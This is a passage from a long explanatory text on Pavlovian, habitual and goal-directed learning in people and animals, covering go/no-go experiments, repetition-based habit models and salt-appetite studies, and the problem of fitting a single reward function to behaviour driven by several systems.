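Tests on people usually reward a button press, so it is impossible to tell whether someone presses because of the reward or because pressing is correct. Guitart-Masip, Huys and colleagues (2012), in *Go and no-go learning in reward and punishment*, separated the two by showing 47 adults four abstract images. After each image, a circle appeared on one side of the screen, and the participant could press the button for that side or do nothing. Two images offered a chance to win £1, and the other two threatened a loss of £1. In each pair, pressing was correct for one image and doing nothing was correct for the other. The correct choice led to the better outcome 80% of the time, and the wrong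 choice 20% of the time. Participants knew that either response could be correct and that the outcomes were partly random, but they had to learn the rest over 60 trials per image.

Participants were better at pressing to win money than to avoid a loss, and better at holding back to avoid a loss than to win money. They also did better overall when pressing was correct. Only 26 of the 47 met the researchers' standard for having learned all four images. *Variability in Action Selection Relates to Striatal Dopamine 2/3 Receptor Availability* (2020) found the same interaction in 75 people. In *The Neural Correlates of Individual Differences in Reinforcement Learning*, Le, Oba and colleagues (2024) replaced the financial losses with painful electric shocks. Their 82 participants did significantly better when they had to press to win than in each of the other three conditions.

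People varied widely around these averages. Moutoussis, Bullmore and colleagues (2018), in *Change, stability, and instability in the Pavlovian guidance of behaviour*, tested 817 people aged 14 to 24, with 36 trials per image. Early in the task, the median participant was slightly worse than chance at holding back to win. Later in the task, at least a quarter had mastered it, but at least another quarter were still worse than chance. When 556 of the participants repeated the task about 18 months later, a quarter were still worse than chance in the later trials.

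### A model of the bias

Guitart-Masip and colleagues compared six models of their participants' choices. The best one gives each option a weight:

weight of pressing = learned value of pressing + b + π × value of the cue

weight of holding back = learned value of holding back

Here b is a general bias towards pressing, and π is the strength of the Pavlovian bias. Prediction errors update all the values, as in the model-free learning described earlier. The value of the cue changes after every trial with that cue, whatever the person did. (This learning is gradual, so it cannot explain why a cue for salt can suddenly become attractive to an animal short of salt.) The exponential choice rule then turns the weights into probabilities, with a little extra noise that the following example leaves out.

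Suppose a win is worth 5 units to a participant, and she is looking at the image for which holding back is correct. She has learned that holding back wins 80% of the time and pressing wins 20% of the time, so their values are 4 and 1. She has pressed on half of the trials, which makes the cue worth 2.5. Let b and π both be 1. Without the Pavlovian term, pressing has a weight of 1 + b = 2 against 4 for holding back, and she holds back 88% of the time. The Pavlovian term adds π × 2.5 = 2.5, which raises the weight of pressing to 4.5. She now presses 62% of the time, even though she has learned that pressing usually wins nothing.

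Winning more often by holding back would make her more likely to press, because it would raise the value of the cue. If she always held back, that value would rise to 4. Pressing would then have a weight of 6, and the model predicts that she would press on 88% of trials.

The rows below show the results for the four images with the same settings and a loss worth −5, assuming that the participant has tried both options equally often.

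| Correct response | Accuracy without the Pavlovian term | Accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|
| Press to win | 98% | Over 99% |
| Press to avoid a loss | 98% | 82% |
| Hold back to avoid a loss | 88% | 99% |
| Hold back to win | 88% | 38% |

The Pavlovian term improves accuracy when the built-in response is correct and can push accuracy below chance when it is wrong. Guitart-Masip and colleagues also tested a model in which people simply weighted wins and losses differently, but it did not fit as well. In the equation, the Pavlovian term looks like a bonus for pressing, but participants receive no such bonus, and they win less money because of the Pavlovian influence.

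Careful instructions and plenty of practice raise people's accuracy on the task above 95%, according to a review by Guitart-Masip, Duzel and colleagues (2014), *Action versus valence in decision making*. People are still slower to press when a loss is possible, so the bias still affects how they act even when they know what to do.

The model simplifies the Pavlovian response by treating it as a tendency to act or not to act. Huys and colleagues had 46 people sort mushrooms on a screen. In one block, acting meant moving the cursor to a mushroom to collect it. In another, it meant getting rid of the mushroom by moving the cursor away or releasing the mouse button. The background showed patterns that had earlier been paired with winning or losing money but had nothing to do with the mushrooms. Patterns linked to gains made people more likely to collect mushrooms and less likely to get rid of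 them, and patterns linked to losses did the opposite. A pattern linked to losses can therefore encourage action when the action is a withdrawal.

### Biased responses and biased learning

A bias in learning could also explain the results of the button task. People may credit a win more readily to acting than to holding back, and may be slow to blame a loss on having held back. We can model this by adding an amount κ to the learning rate when pressing leads to a win, and subtracting κ when holding back leads to a loss. If the ordinary learning rate is 0.3 and κ is 0.1, a first win worth 5 would raise the value of pressing from 0 to 2, but the value of holding back only from 0 to 1.5.

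When only one button can be correct, biased learning and a Pavlovian response bias both make people press more for images that offer a win. To tell the two biases apart, Swart, Froböse and colleagues gave 106 people two buttons (*Catecholaminergic challenge uncovers distinct Pavlovian and instrumental mechanisms of motivated (in)action*, 2017). Each of eight images had one correct response: left, right or neither. After a left press wins, biased learning makes another left press more likely, whereas a Pavlovian response bias makes presses of both buttons more likely, including the one that has never won.

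Participants made more presses, both correct and incorrect, for images that offered a win. A coloured border marked these images, and the difference appeared on the first trial, before participants could have learned anything from the outcomes. This suggests a response bias. But the best-fitting model included biased learning as well as a response bias, and the evidence for biased learning was stronger.

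Swart, Frank and colleagues (2018), in *Frontal network dynamics reflect neurocomputational mechanisms for reducing maladaptive biases*, found both biases again in 34 people. Adding biased learning to the model lowered the median estimate of π from 0.6 to 0.4, so earlier studies with one button probably overestimated the Pavlovian response. Biased learning builds up with experience, while the response bias matters most at the start, when the person has learned little about the actions.

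Vahedi, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Motivational Biases in Go and Nogo Learning From Immediate Versus Delayed Feedback*, found little of the biased learning they expected. Their 56 participants saw the outcome of each choice after either 0.5 or 6.5 seconds. The researchers predicted that the longer delay would weaken the bias, because learning from delayed feedback is thought to rely less on the striatum and more on the hippocampus, a region important for conscious memory. The bias was clearly present in both groups and did not differ significantly between them. However, with 28 people in each group, the estimate was too imprecise to show that the delay makes no difference.

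A response bias explained these participants' choices better than biased learning did, and recordings of brain activity showed no evidence that feedback had a greater effect after a press than after holding back. But Vahedi and colleagues used the version of the task with one correct button, which separates the two explanations poorly, and biased learning fitted some individuals better. The researchers add that the bias also appears in people who learn by watching someone else play. Observers make no choices, so they can't be giving too much credit to their own actions, although they might give too much to the other player's.

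Other recent work favours biased learning. *Prefrontal signals precede striatal signals for biased credit assignment* (2024), a study of 36 people using two buttons, attributes the bias to how the brain assigns credit for outcomes to actions. In *Impaired midfrontal‑motor theta phase synchronization characterizes maladaptive motivational behavior* (2026), participants chose between pairs of images after learning. They preferred images for which pressing had been correct, and differences in the outcomes could not explain this. A pure response bias would not predict this preference, because participants were no longer deciding whether to press. People probably have both a response bias and a learning bias, and the one-button task cannot show how large each is.

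### When actions make no difference

So far π has been a fixed number for each person. Dorfman and Gershman (2019), in *Controllability governs the balance between Pavlovian and instrumental action selection*, propose that the strength of the Pavlovian bias depends on how much control a person seems to have. In their theory, the brain has a Pavlovian predictor of reward, which uses only the cue, and an instrumental predictor, which uses the cue and the action. The instrumental predictor can represent everything the Pavlovian one can, but it divides the same experience between more possibilities, so chance is more likely to distort its predictions. If rewards arrive at the same rate whatever a person does, she will predict them better by ignoring her actions.

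The brain weights each predictor by how probable it is given the evidence so far. Suppose someone sees a new cue ten times, presses on five trials and holds back on the other five, and wins on three of the presses and two of the other trials. If all win rates were equally likely beforehand, the Pavlovian predictor, which uses only the cue, gives this sequence a probability of 1 in 2,772, and the predictor that includes actions gives it 1 in 3,600. If the two predictors were equally probable at the start, the Pavlovian one now has a weight of 0.56. If four presses and only one of the other trials had won, the first probability would not change, but the second would be 1 in 900 and the Pavlovian weight would be 0.25.

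To test the theory, Dorfman and Gershman used three cues. Pressing won 75% of the time for one cue, and holding back won 75% of the time for another. For the third cue, a decoy, pressing won 50% of the time in the low-control condition and 80% in the high-control condition. They measured the bias as the difference in accuracy between the first two cues, which were the same in both conditions.

The bias was larger with the low-control decoy, as the theory predicts. A general habit of pressing would have produced the opposite result, because the high-control decoy rewarded pressing more often. But the effects were small, at 0.31 standard deviations in the first experiment (185 people) and 0.18 in the second (129 people). Both only just reached statistical significance, after the researchers had excluded about 30% of recruits because they responded inaccurately. The bias also faded during the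 task, which is stronger evidence that its strength is not fixed.

None of these cues threatened a loss, but if the theory is right, low control should also make people hold back more when a loss is possible. Gershman, Guitart-Masip and Cavanagh (2021), in *Neural signatures of arbitration between Pavlovian and instrumental action selection*, applied the model to two earlier experiments that included losses. A model with a changing Pavlovian weight again fitted best. The bias towards pressing increased with this weight for cues that offered a win, but hardly changed for cues that threatened a loss. The researchers suggest that most people start out expecting good things from any cue, so Pavlovian control first encourages them to press for a loss cue and later discourages them. One experiment showed this reversal clearly, while the other had too few trials for a reliable test.

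### Is the bias a rational strategy?

The theory justifies ignoring one's actions when predicting reward, because it is wasteful to keep track of actions that make no difference. But it does not justify a Pavlovian response such as pressing. If pressing and holding back are equally good, an agent might as well do either, and if pressing takes any effort, it should hold back.

To explain why people approach good cues in particular, we also have to assume that approaching good things and avoiding bad ones usually worked for our ancestors. Guitart-Masip and colleagues make this claim in their review, and suggest that the benefit of not having to learn these responses outweighs the occasional mistake. This is plausible, but none of these experiments tests it. If both arguments are right, a reasonable design would start with the response that usually works and abandon it as evidence about the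 present situation comes in.

A rational agent would then have to abandon the response at the right time. Someone who saw the image that requires holding back 36 times, and pressed on half of those trials, would typically win about 4 times by pressing and 14 times by holding back. By the same calculation as before, the odds that actions matter would be about 100 to 1, and the Pavlovian weight would be close to zero. Yet a quarter or more of the participants tested by Moutoussis and colleagues were still doing worse than chance late in a task of that length.

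Some of them may have had much weaker evidence. Someone who pressed 33 times and won 7 times, but held back only 3 times and won twice, would have odds of 2 to 1 that actions matter for this image. Her inference would be reasonable given what she had seen, but her choices would not be, because holding back a few more times would have taught her a great deal at little risk. The Pavlovian bias stops people from collecting the evidence that would correct it.

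The decoy experiments raise a different difficulty, because an uncontrollable decoy made people do worse on other cues, for which their actions did matter. If control tends to be a feature of whole situations, a person who finds one thing uncontrollable should expect the same of the next, but in this task that expectation was wrong. The theory also does not yet cover the pigeons, as Dorfman and Gershman acknowledge. A pigeon that loses its food by pecking has complete control over whether the food arrives. Uncertainty does not explain why fully instructed people are slower to press when they might lose money, either.

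Some evidence suggests, however, that people give up the Pavlovian bias when they can do better. Moutoussis and colleagues found that the bias was weaker in people with higher IQs and fell with practice. But among 61 people who repeated the task after six months, the first and second estimates of a person's bias were not significantly correlated. At most, we can say that Pavlovian responding is a good default that people often fail to give up when they should.

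### Rewards available now

Pavlovian responses may also help to explain impatience. In the model, a cue has a stronger effect when it predicts a more valuable reward. Burghoorn, Scheres and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Pavlovian impatience* that immediate rewards have an additional effect, even on someone who values them no more than delayed ones. The 184 participants in the final sample first chose repeatedly between €28 in 120 days and various amounts today, until the researchers found the amount today that each person considered equally good. These two rewards were then the prizes in a button task, where participants had to press for some cues and hold back for others.

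Anticipating the immediate reward made people more likely to press. An earlier study by some of the same researchers found no such effect, but its cues were irrelevant to the task and its prizes did not differ in timing. The two rewards may not have been exactly matched, because participants could have felt the same attraction to immediate money while making the choices that set the amounts. They would then have accepted too little money today as equal to €28 later, and the experiment would have underestimated the effect.

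If the effect is real, Ruth's stop for a pastry on her way to the pharmacy may not show that she cares little about tomorrow. An optimal agent with her rewards would choose the bakery only if it gave tomorrow little weight, but Ruth might give tomorrow's medicine its full weight and still walk towards the smell of bread because the pastry is there now.

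## Does each system pursue a reward of its own?

Ruth's plan, her habit and the smell of bread pulled her in three directions on one short walk. Each system might pursue its own reward, such as getting home for the habitual system and pastry for the Pavlovian system. They might all pursue the same reward, but with some using older information than others. A system might also produce behaviour without pursuing any reward. To distinguish between these possibilities, experimenters change how good an outcome is, or what an action leads to, and observe whether the behaviour changes and how soon.

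### Habits with and without values

If habits come from model-free learning, they have a reward behind them, although it may be out of date, as it is when the man at the vending machines keeps pressing A after eating a box of chocolates. Kevin Miller, Amitai Shenhav and Elliot Ludvig proposed instead that habits contain no values at all. In their model, each action strengthens the link between that action and the situation, and weakens the links to the alternatives, whatever the result. The formula resembles the one for stored values, but with the action in place of the reward:

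new strength = old strength + learning rate × (action taken − old strength)

Here "action taken" is 1 for the action the person took and 0 for the others. Suppose the man's link to A has a strength of 0.9 and his link to B a strength of 0.1, with a learning rate of 0.2. If he presses A and gets chocolate he barely wants, the strength of A still rises to 0.92. With habit alone, he would keep pressing A, so something else, such as planning, has to make him press B. If he instead presses B three times from the starting strengths, A falls to 0.46 and B rises to 0.54, and habit then favours B.

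An overtrained rat keeps pressing a lever for food it no longer wants. Outcome devaluation cannot show whether this is because pressing has a stored value or because repetition alone has linked pressing to the situation, since both accounts explain the behaviour. Bad results can distinguish them, because they should lower a stored value, while a link that depends only on repetition should strengthen each time the rat presses, whatever the result.

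### Repeating mistakes

Collins (2025), in *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account*, used this difference to look for stored values in seven datasets covering 594 people, including children and people with schizophrenia. In six of the datasets, people saw pictures one at a time and learned by trial and error which of three keys went with each. The feedback was always truthful. Each block had two to six pictures, each shown 10 to 15 times.

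With two or three pictures, people can hold the right key for each in working memory, the short-lived store we use to keep a phone number in mind while dialling. With six, they also need a slower process, which researchers had assumed was model-free learning.

Each picture had two wrong keys. Suppose someone has pressed one of them three times for the picture of a cat, and the other once. Under model-free learning, each failure lowers a key's stored value, so her next mistake should usually be the one she has made less often. With few pictures, people tended to err in this way. With six pictures, this tendency disappeared in four of the five datasets that went up to six. In two datasets it reversed late in learning, when people with many pictures tended to repeat the mistake they had made more often. Random pressing cannot explain this, because if people had pressed at random often enough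 to hide the tendency, they would have been much less accurate than they were.

Collins compared models that combined working memory with a slower process. When the slower process was model-free learning, the models wrongly predicted that people would still avoid their past mistakes when learning six pictures. Making the slower process ignore failures did not correct this prediction, because working memory still steered the simulated people away from their mistakes. In the model that fitted best in all six datasets, the slower process treated "incorrect" the same as "correct", so it recorded only how often the person had pressed each key for each picture. The seventh dataset, from 34 people, gave the same result, although the right key earned positive feedback only 92% or 77% of the time.

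Neither part of this model can do the task well alone, because working memory forgets too quickly to cope with many pictures, and repetition strengthens wrong answers as readily as right ones. They can succeed together, though, as a simplified example shows. Suppose working memory controls half of a person's choices and picks the right key 60% of the time. Habit controls the other half and picks whichever key she has pressed most often for that picture. Once the right key is ahead, habit always picks it, and her overall accuracy is 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 100% = 80%. Habit has raised her accuracy above working memory's 60% without any information about reward. But if a wrong key gets ahead through early bad luck, habit repeats the mistake, and her accuracy is only 30%.

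Collins also simulated a choice between two options that were rewarded with different probabilities. Habit alone performed at chance, however large the difference. When working memory controlled half of the choices, habit learned to favour the better option, and its preferences closely resembled those of an agent that stores values. A researcher could therefore fit a model-free learner to this behaviour and estimate values that the simulated agent never stored.

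People may still learn stored values despite this result. A model with all three processes could also reproduce the pattern of mistakes, though it fitted the data less well than the best-fitting model. Collins accepts that other tasks might bring out model-free learning. She also points to experiments that test people long after learning, when working memory can no longer help. The results of those experiments fit standard reward learning.

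### A teaching signal for actions

If repetition is a separate form of learning, we might expect the brain to have a signal that tracks actions regardless of reward. Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025), in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, found one in mice. To get a drink, each mouse had to poke its nose into a central port, listen to tones, and go left or right depending on whether most were high or low. The researchers measured dopamine in the tail of the striatum, its rear part.

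They were looking for an action prediction error, the difference between the action an animal takes and how strongly the situation predicted it. If a mouse goes left after high tones 90% of the time, going left after another high tone produces an error of 0.1. If an unfamiliar sound predicts left and right equally, going left produces an error of 0.5.

The dopamine signal matched this definition. It accompanied movements towards the opposite side of the body from the recording site, and it shrank as the mice learned the task. It grew again when the researchers replaced a familiar sound with white noise. Changing the size of the reward did not significantly affect the signal, whereas dopamine in the ventral striatum responded to reward in the usual way.

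When the researchers triggered dopamine release in the tail of the striatum as mice chose a side, the mice gradually became more likely to choose that side. The effect did not seem to come from pleasure, since the mice showed no preference for a place where they received the same stimulation. Triggering the release at the outcome instead of during the choice had no effect.

Mice without a working striatal tail learned more slowly than other mice and never became as accurate. Briefly switching off cells in the tail had no significant effect early in training, but increasingly disrupted choices once the mice were right more than about 65% of the time. In simulations, a learner driven only by action prediction errors stayed at chance, while one that also learned from reward did better than one that learned from reward alone. As in Collins's model, the right response is first learned by one process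 and then preserved by repetition.

These experiments do not establish that the signal causes habits in the usual sense. According to Sainsbury Wellcome Centre's *Scientists discover new way the brain learns* (2025), the team was still testing whether habits need the signal. The same region also responds to threats such as loud noises, possibly through different neurons. Collins's participants may not have relied on this signal, because they formed their associations within 15 presentations of a picture, while the mice trained over many sessions.

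Dopamine elsewhere in the striatum also signals more than reward. In *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025) recorded dopamine release in rats that were learning which neutral cues followed one another. The release tracked errors in predicting those cues as well as errors in predicting reward. Finding that a dopamine signal underlies a behaviour therefore does not show that reward drives the behaviour.

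A habit built by repetition can still reflect what an animal or person valued in the past. Greenstreet and colleagues point out that the mice first repeated their actions in pursuit of reward, so the resulting links preserve a kind of long-term value. Ruth turns towards home at the corner because she has usually wanted to go home. On this account, her habit is a record of her earlier choices and has no reward of its own.

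### Too little memory in a stored value

Stored values may also describe people poorly even when they are clearly learning from reward. Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning*, had 862 people choose repeatedly between four options, each worth between 1 and 100 points. The points drifted over 150 trials, so people had to keep learning. The best conventional model kept one stored value for each option and added a tendency to repeat or avoid the last choice. It correctly predicted 60.6% of the choices of people whose data were not used to fit it, where guessing would get 25%. A neural network that could use the history of choices and rewards in any way predicted 68.3%.

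Eckstein and colleagues kept the conventional model's structure but let neural networks learn the rules for updating the one number it stores for each option, to find out what the model lacked. This version could use almost any formula to combine a new reward with an old value, yet it predicted only 60.8% of choices. The problem was therefore that one number per option holds too little information about the past, not that the formula was wrong. The models that succeeded stored more of that information.

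This result is evidence against a simple running average, but it does not suggest that repetition explains the choices better than reward does. The participants scored far above chance, and the better models still used the rewards participants had received. The task is also a weak test of habits, because no single response stayed the best for long.

### Learning from a win that meant nothing

Other recent experiments suggest that people do assign value automatically, even when they know they shouldn't. In *Automatic value learning results in counterproductive human behavior* (Ben-Artzi, Pereg and colleagues, 2026), participants chose between two coloured leaves to sell to a wizard, who cared only about colour. The wind blew each leaf to the left or right at random. Everyone had to pass a quiz on these rules before starting.

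On some trials, both colours differed from those on the trial before. A win with a red leaf on the left should not then affect whether someone picks a blue or a yellow leaf, or which side they choose. Yet people chose the same side as before 47% of the time after a win and 44% after no win. In a version without the story, the figures were 48% and 43%. All four are below 50% because people tended to switch sides, but a general tendency to switch would not explain the difference between wins and no wins.

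The effect appeared among 504 people in the first experiment. In the second, it persisted through three days of practice and may have grown slightly. When the researchers made location relevant and colour irrelevant, people assigned value to colour instead. Another experiment replicated the effect while controlling for simple associations between a feature and the reward that appeared with it. Participants who relied more on the irrelevant feature chose the better option less often and earned smaller bonuses. Simulated agents showed the same relationship, which supports the idea that assigning value to the irrelevant feature caused the losses.

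Misunderstood instructions are an unlikely explanation. Ben-Artzi and colleagues reanalysed data from 50 people who had played Feher da Silva and Hare's story-based version of the two-step task, and found that these people were also more likely to choose the same side after a win.

Collins's model does not easily explain these results. Its slow process strengthens a choice equally after success and failure, and its working memory should not credit a side of the screen that the person knows is irrelevant. But the effect was only a few percentage points and was no longer reliable after three trials, so it could be a brief trace of a recent win rather than a value that builds up over months and produces a habit. Neither study devalued an outcome after long training, so neither directly shows why people persist with an action whose outcome they no longer want.

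Most likely, reward automatically influences what people do next, and repetition strengthens whatever they do often. Repetition seems to better explain an action as familiar as Ruth's turn at the corner, which brings no distinct reward.

### Salt and the value of a cue

A Pavlovian response depends on whether a cue predicts something good or bad. But if it used only a stored value, it would change gradually with experience. In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"* (Robinson and Berridge, 2013), rats responded to a change they had never experienced.

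A metal lever came out of the wall with a sound, and then a tube squirted liquid about three times as salty as seawater into the rat's mouth. A second lever, on the opposite wall, was followed by sugar solution, and a third by nothing. The rats could not affect what they received. They learned to approach and nibble the sugar lever and to turn away from the salt lever, sometimes pressing themselves against the far wall.

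After at least 50 pairings, the researchers injected the rats with drugs that imitate the body's signals of salt deficiency, a state the rats had never been in. The next day, they presented the levers again without any liquid. The rats approached, sniffed and gnawed the salt lever the first time it appeared. They were no keener on the sugar lever than before, and they still ignored the third one. Once their salt levels had recovered, the salt lever attracted them much less, although they had not tasted the intensely salty solution in the meantime.

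A stored value could not have changed so quickly, because the rats had not yet tasted the liquid in their new state. Suppose the salt lever's value was −5 after training, the liquid would now be worth +5, and the learning rate is 0.2. A rat would have to taste the liquid four times before the lever's value rose above zero, moving from −5 to −3, −1.4, −0.1 and then 0.9.

Dayan and Berridge (2014), in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning*, conclude that the lever must have predicted saltiness itself, separately from how unpleasant salt had been. Otherwise the new need for salt could not have changed the response to one lever without changing the response to the others. Memory of the taste alone cannot explain the change, because every memory the rats had of it was bad. Their brains must have combined the prediction of salt with the body's current need to produce a value the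 rats had never experienced.

An earlier model, presented in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (Zhang, Berridge and colleagues, 2009), gives one way to do this. It starts with the learned value of a cue and adjusts it for the animal's present state. Hunger might multiply the value of a food cue by 2, and a full stomach might multiply it by 0.1. Multiplying by a positive number cannot turn a negative value positive, so the model adds an amount for salt instead. If the learned value is −1.3 and salt deficiency adds 3, the cue is now worth 1.7. This describes the reversal, but it does not explain how the brain applies the adjustment to salt and not to sugar. That requires the cue to carry information about which outcome is coming.

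Research also suggests that the brain's response to salt itself depends on need. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that tasting salt normally reduced the activity of rats' dopamine neurons below its resting level. After salt depletion, the same taste produced peaks in activity larger than those for sugar.

Pavlovian responses therefore seem to depend on a system of valuation, part of which is innate and responds to the body's needs. But a rat that gnaws a lever is not choosing the best way to get salt, since the lever was not salty and pressing it had never produced any. "Pursuing a reward" suggests that an animal adjusts its actions to obtain something, and animals often fail to adjust their Pavlovian responses in this way.

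A cue can also make an animal want something that it doesn't expect to enjoy. In the model of Zhang and colleagues, drugs that increase the brain's response to cues can make someone with an addiction want a drug more intensely without changing how pleasant they expect it to be. They could correctly predict that taking it will be disappointing and still want it.

Some Pavlovian cues don't adjust like the salt lever. In some experiments, animals continue to work harder when they encounter a cue for food that has since become associated with sickness. A stored value would explain this, but Dayan and Berridge suggest another possibility, which they call defocusing. After long training, a cue might bring to mind "tasty food" in general rather than a particular food, so making one food unpleasant would have little effect on the response to the cue. The smell of bread might attract Ruth in this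 way, as a sign of something good to eat, even though she has had enough of pastries. The two explanations differ in what information can change the response. Under defocusing, someone drawn by the smell of street food might lose interest after reading that street food in that city is unhygienic, whereas a stored value alone would not change with that information.

### Finding out what an outcome is worth

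Goal-directed control requires an animal to know what an outcome is worth now. Rats sometimes have to taste a food while full before they press a lever less for it. *Animal emotion* describes a similar result for hunger. Balleine trained rats to press for new foods when they were not hungry. When the rats later became hungry, they pressed no more than before unless they had already eaten the food while hungry.

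Incentive learning is learning how good an outcome is in a particular bodily state. *The positive valence system, adaptive behaviour and the origins of reward* describes an experiment in which hungry rats could press a lever or pull a chain, with one action earning food pellets and the other sugar solution. When the rats were thirsty instead of hungry, they worked harder for the solution only if they had already drunk it while thirsty. *Orbital frontal cortex updates state-induced value change for decision-making* reports incentive learning in mice that were allowed to drink sugar solution while hungrier than they had been in training.

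We can picture the planner's utilities as a table with a row for each outcome and a column for each bodily state. A rat trained while hungry has an entry of, say, 10 for "pellet when hungry" and none for "pellet when full". It acts as if the missing entry were also 10 until it eats a pellet on a full stomach and learns a lower value. Its planning may be faultless, but it relies on a wrong estimate of how good the food will be. The goal-directed and Pavlovian systems may therefore differ here because the planner has not yet learned what the body needs, even if both systems have the same goals.

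Incentive learning is hard to reconcile with the salt experiment. Rats trained while hungry did not seem to know that sugar solution would be especially welcome when they were thirsty, whereas rats in the salt experiment responded to a need for salt they had never felt before. One explanation is that Pavlovian responses have direct access to the body's needs and goal-directed actions do not. But Dayan and Berridge also cite older studies in which rats newly short of salt worked for it, so the division cannot be complete, at least for salt.

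The essay *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* proposes that the important difference is how soon the outcome is due. The salt arrived in the rat's mouth as soon as the lever withdrew. In the lever-pressing experiments, the rat had to walk to a food tray and push open a flap. According to the essay, innate circuits track which tastes the body needs, but they receive information only about what is about to happen. Plans for more distant outcomes depend on values learned from experience.

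This would explain why Balleine's rats lost interest in the tray as soon as they were full but still pressed the lever. Opening the flap is an action with a consequence, just like pressing the lever, but the food follows much sooner. A later experiment found that incentive learning mattered more for distant consequences than for nearly immediate ones. However, a flap in front of food may smell of food, so opening it could be partly a Pavlovian approach. We can't tell from these results whether closeness in time or the type of control makes the difference.

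### Rewards that a goal creates

People can also treat something as a reward because they have just decided, or been asked, to aim for it. In *Reward function compression facilitates goal-dependent reinforcement learning*, Molinaro and Collins (2026) had people learn which of three keys went with each of six pictures. In some blocks, a correct answer earned a point. In others, it produced an abstract image that the computer had labelled "Goal" at the start of the trial, while a wrong answer produced one labelled "Nongoal". People learned from these images even though the images had no value of their own.

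People learned less efficiently from the images than from points, even when the goal image stayed the same throughout a block. Among the 54 people in the first experiment, accuracy was about 6 or 7 percentage points lower. It fell further as the number of different goal images in a block rose from one to four, although only one was relevant on any trial. People still recognised the goal images equally well, so their difficulty seemed to be in using the images to learn.

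The researchers suggest that people first have to hold the goal in working memory and compare it with each outcome, which leaves less capacity for learning the keys. With practice, people may replace a list of goals with a simple rule, such as "purple is good", and store it in long-term memory. To test this, the researchers gave 51 people blocks of trials with eight shapes as outcomes, four of them goals. In some blocks, a single feature, such as whether the shape was filled in, separated the goals from the rest. In others, people had to consider shape, colour and fill together. Accuracy was about 8 percentage points higher when a simple rule worked, even though people saw each shape equally often in both types of block.

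People also found it harder to recognise the goals when there was no simple rule, which might have explained the difference. But the simple rule's advantage remained after the researchers adjusted for mistakes in recognising them. The experiments support some kind of simplification but don't show how the brain carries it out.

A single reward function can still describe this behaviour if the state includes the current goal, just as it can include hunger. The function would give a purple image a reward of 1 while purple is the goal and 0 otherwise. But we would still need to explain why the person adopted that goal. Rigoli points out that someone who follows an experimenter's instructions may see no value in the task itself. They may want to feel capable, avoid boredom or impress the experimenter. The purple image would then be a means to one of these ends, even though it works as a reward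 in learning.

### Acquiring new ends

Some ends are presumably innate. Rigoli includes food, water, sexual partners and the avoidance of pain, and argues from studies of young children that company and curiosity are innate ends too. It is less clear whether people can acquire new ends or only learn new means to the innate ones.

A cue that has repeatedly come before food can itself motivate an animal, an effect called conditioned reinforcement. Rats will press a lever just to see a light that used to precede food. They might do this only because they still hope the light will bring food. Parkinson and colleagues tested this in 2005 by pairing a cue with sugar solution, then pairing the solution with sickness to make it unpleasant. The rats still pressed a lever to produce the cue. Rigoli concludes that the cue had become valuable in itself.

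This is good evidence that the rats were not working for the sugar as they now valued it, but it does not prove that they valued the cue for its own sake. The cue might have kept a stored value from the time when sugar was good. Or, through defocusing, the rats might have expected something tasty but not sugar in particular. One test would be to present the cue many times with nothing after it. An out-of-date stored value should then fade, whereas a cue the rats valued for its own sake should keep its appeal.

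People can also acquire ends from one another. Someone who sees a cue bring another person a reward may come to value the cue, which is a vicarious form of conditioned reinforcement. Rigoli distinguishes this from imitative incentive learning, in which a person adopts an end because someone else pursues it. He suggests that imitative incentive learning evolved because it helps people cooperate and learn from others. A child might start collecting stamps because an older sister does, and still care about them long after the sister has stopped. If people acquire ends this way, a record of someone's behaviour over many years could reflect several reward functions in succession, even if goal-directed planning had controlled every action.

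## What happens when one reward function is fitted to behaviour from several systems?

The man at the vending machines has just finished a box of chocolates. Another piece is worth 1 to him and water is worth 4, but he presses machine A out of habit and gets chocolate. On the next floor up, he finds a machine he has never used, with one button for chocolate and another for water. He has no stored values for these buttons, so he plans and picks water.

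An observer who wants one reward function for both choices might start by giving a reward to each outcome. Choosing chocolate is optimal only if chocolate is worth at least as much as water, and choosing water is optimal only if the reverse is true, so both are optimal only if the two are worth the same. But equal rewards would give the person choosing no reason to favour chocolate on one floor and water on the other, yet he reliably does.

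The noisy-rational choice rule avoids this problem by treating some of his choices as mistakes. Suppose his habit persists when he is full, so that he still picks chocolate 80% of the time downstairs and 20% of the time upstairs. If the observer sees 90 choices downstairs and 10 upstairs, 74 of the 100 will be for chocolate. With β = 1, the best-fitting rewards make chocolate worth about 1 more than water. If the observer instead sees 10 choices downstairs and 90 upstairs, only 26 will be for chocolate, and water comes out worth about 1 more. The man wants the same thing in both cases, but the inferred reward changes because the observer saw more of his choices on a different floor.

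A reward that also depends on the machine can make both choices optimal. If pressing A carries a bonus of 4, chocolate from A is worth 5, which beats water at 4, and the machine upstairs is unaffected. However, the only evidence for the bonus is that he presses A, which is what the bonus was meant to explain. The bonus also implies that removing machine A would make him worse off, reducing his reward from 5 to 4, when in fact he would be better off because he would get the water he wants. And since he gives up on A after enough disappointing pieces of chocolate, the bonus would have to shrink with each one. The observer could allow for this by including the man's whole history of presses in the state, but the resulting reward function would describe how he learns and contain little information about what he wants.

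### Adding the systems together

Many models combine the systems into a single number for each action. This number measures how strongly a person is inclined to take the action, not a reward the systems share. Inclinations can be added up whether or not they come from a common reward. In the hybrid model, with a weight of 0.39 on planning, machine A has a net value of 6.49 just after the chocolates and machine B has 4. Upstairs, where all the stored values are 0, the same formula gives 0.39 × 1 = 0.39 for chocolate and 0.39 × 4 = 1.56 for water. The number for chocolate has fallen from 6.49 to 0.39, even though the chocolate is the same and he is just as full.

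The same is true of the Pavlovian bias, which can weight pressing more heavily than holding back, even when a person has learned that holding back wins more often.

Behaviour produced by several systems can still maximise a single reward function. This would happen if each system had its own fixed reward for every outcome, correctly predicted what each action would lead to, and discounted the future at the same rate as the others, and if the person maximised the sum of the systems' values. The person's reward function would then be the sum of the systems' rewards. Habits don't meet these conditions because they rely on out-of-date information, and Pavlovian responses don't because they occur whether or not they obtain anything. Even two systems that both plan perfectly can fail to meet them, for example by discounting the future at different rates.

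### Doughnuts and kale

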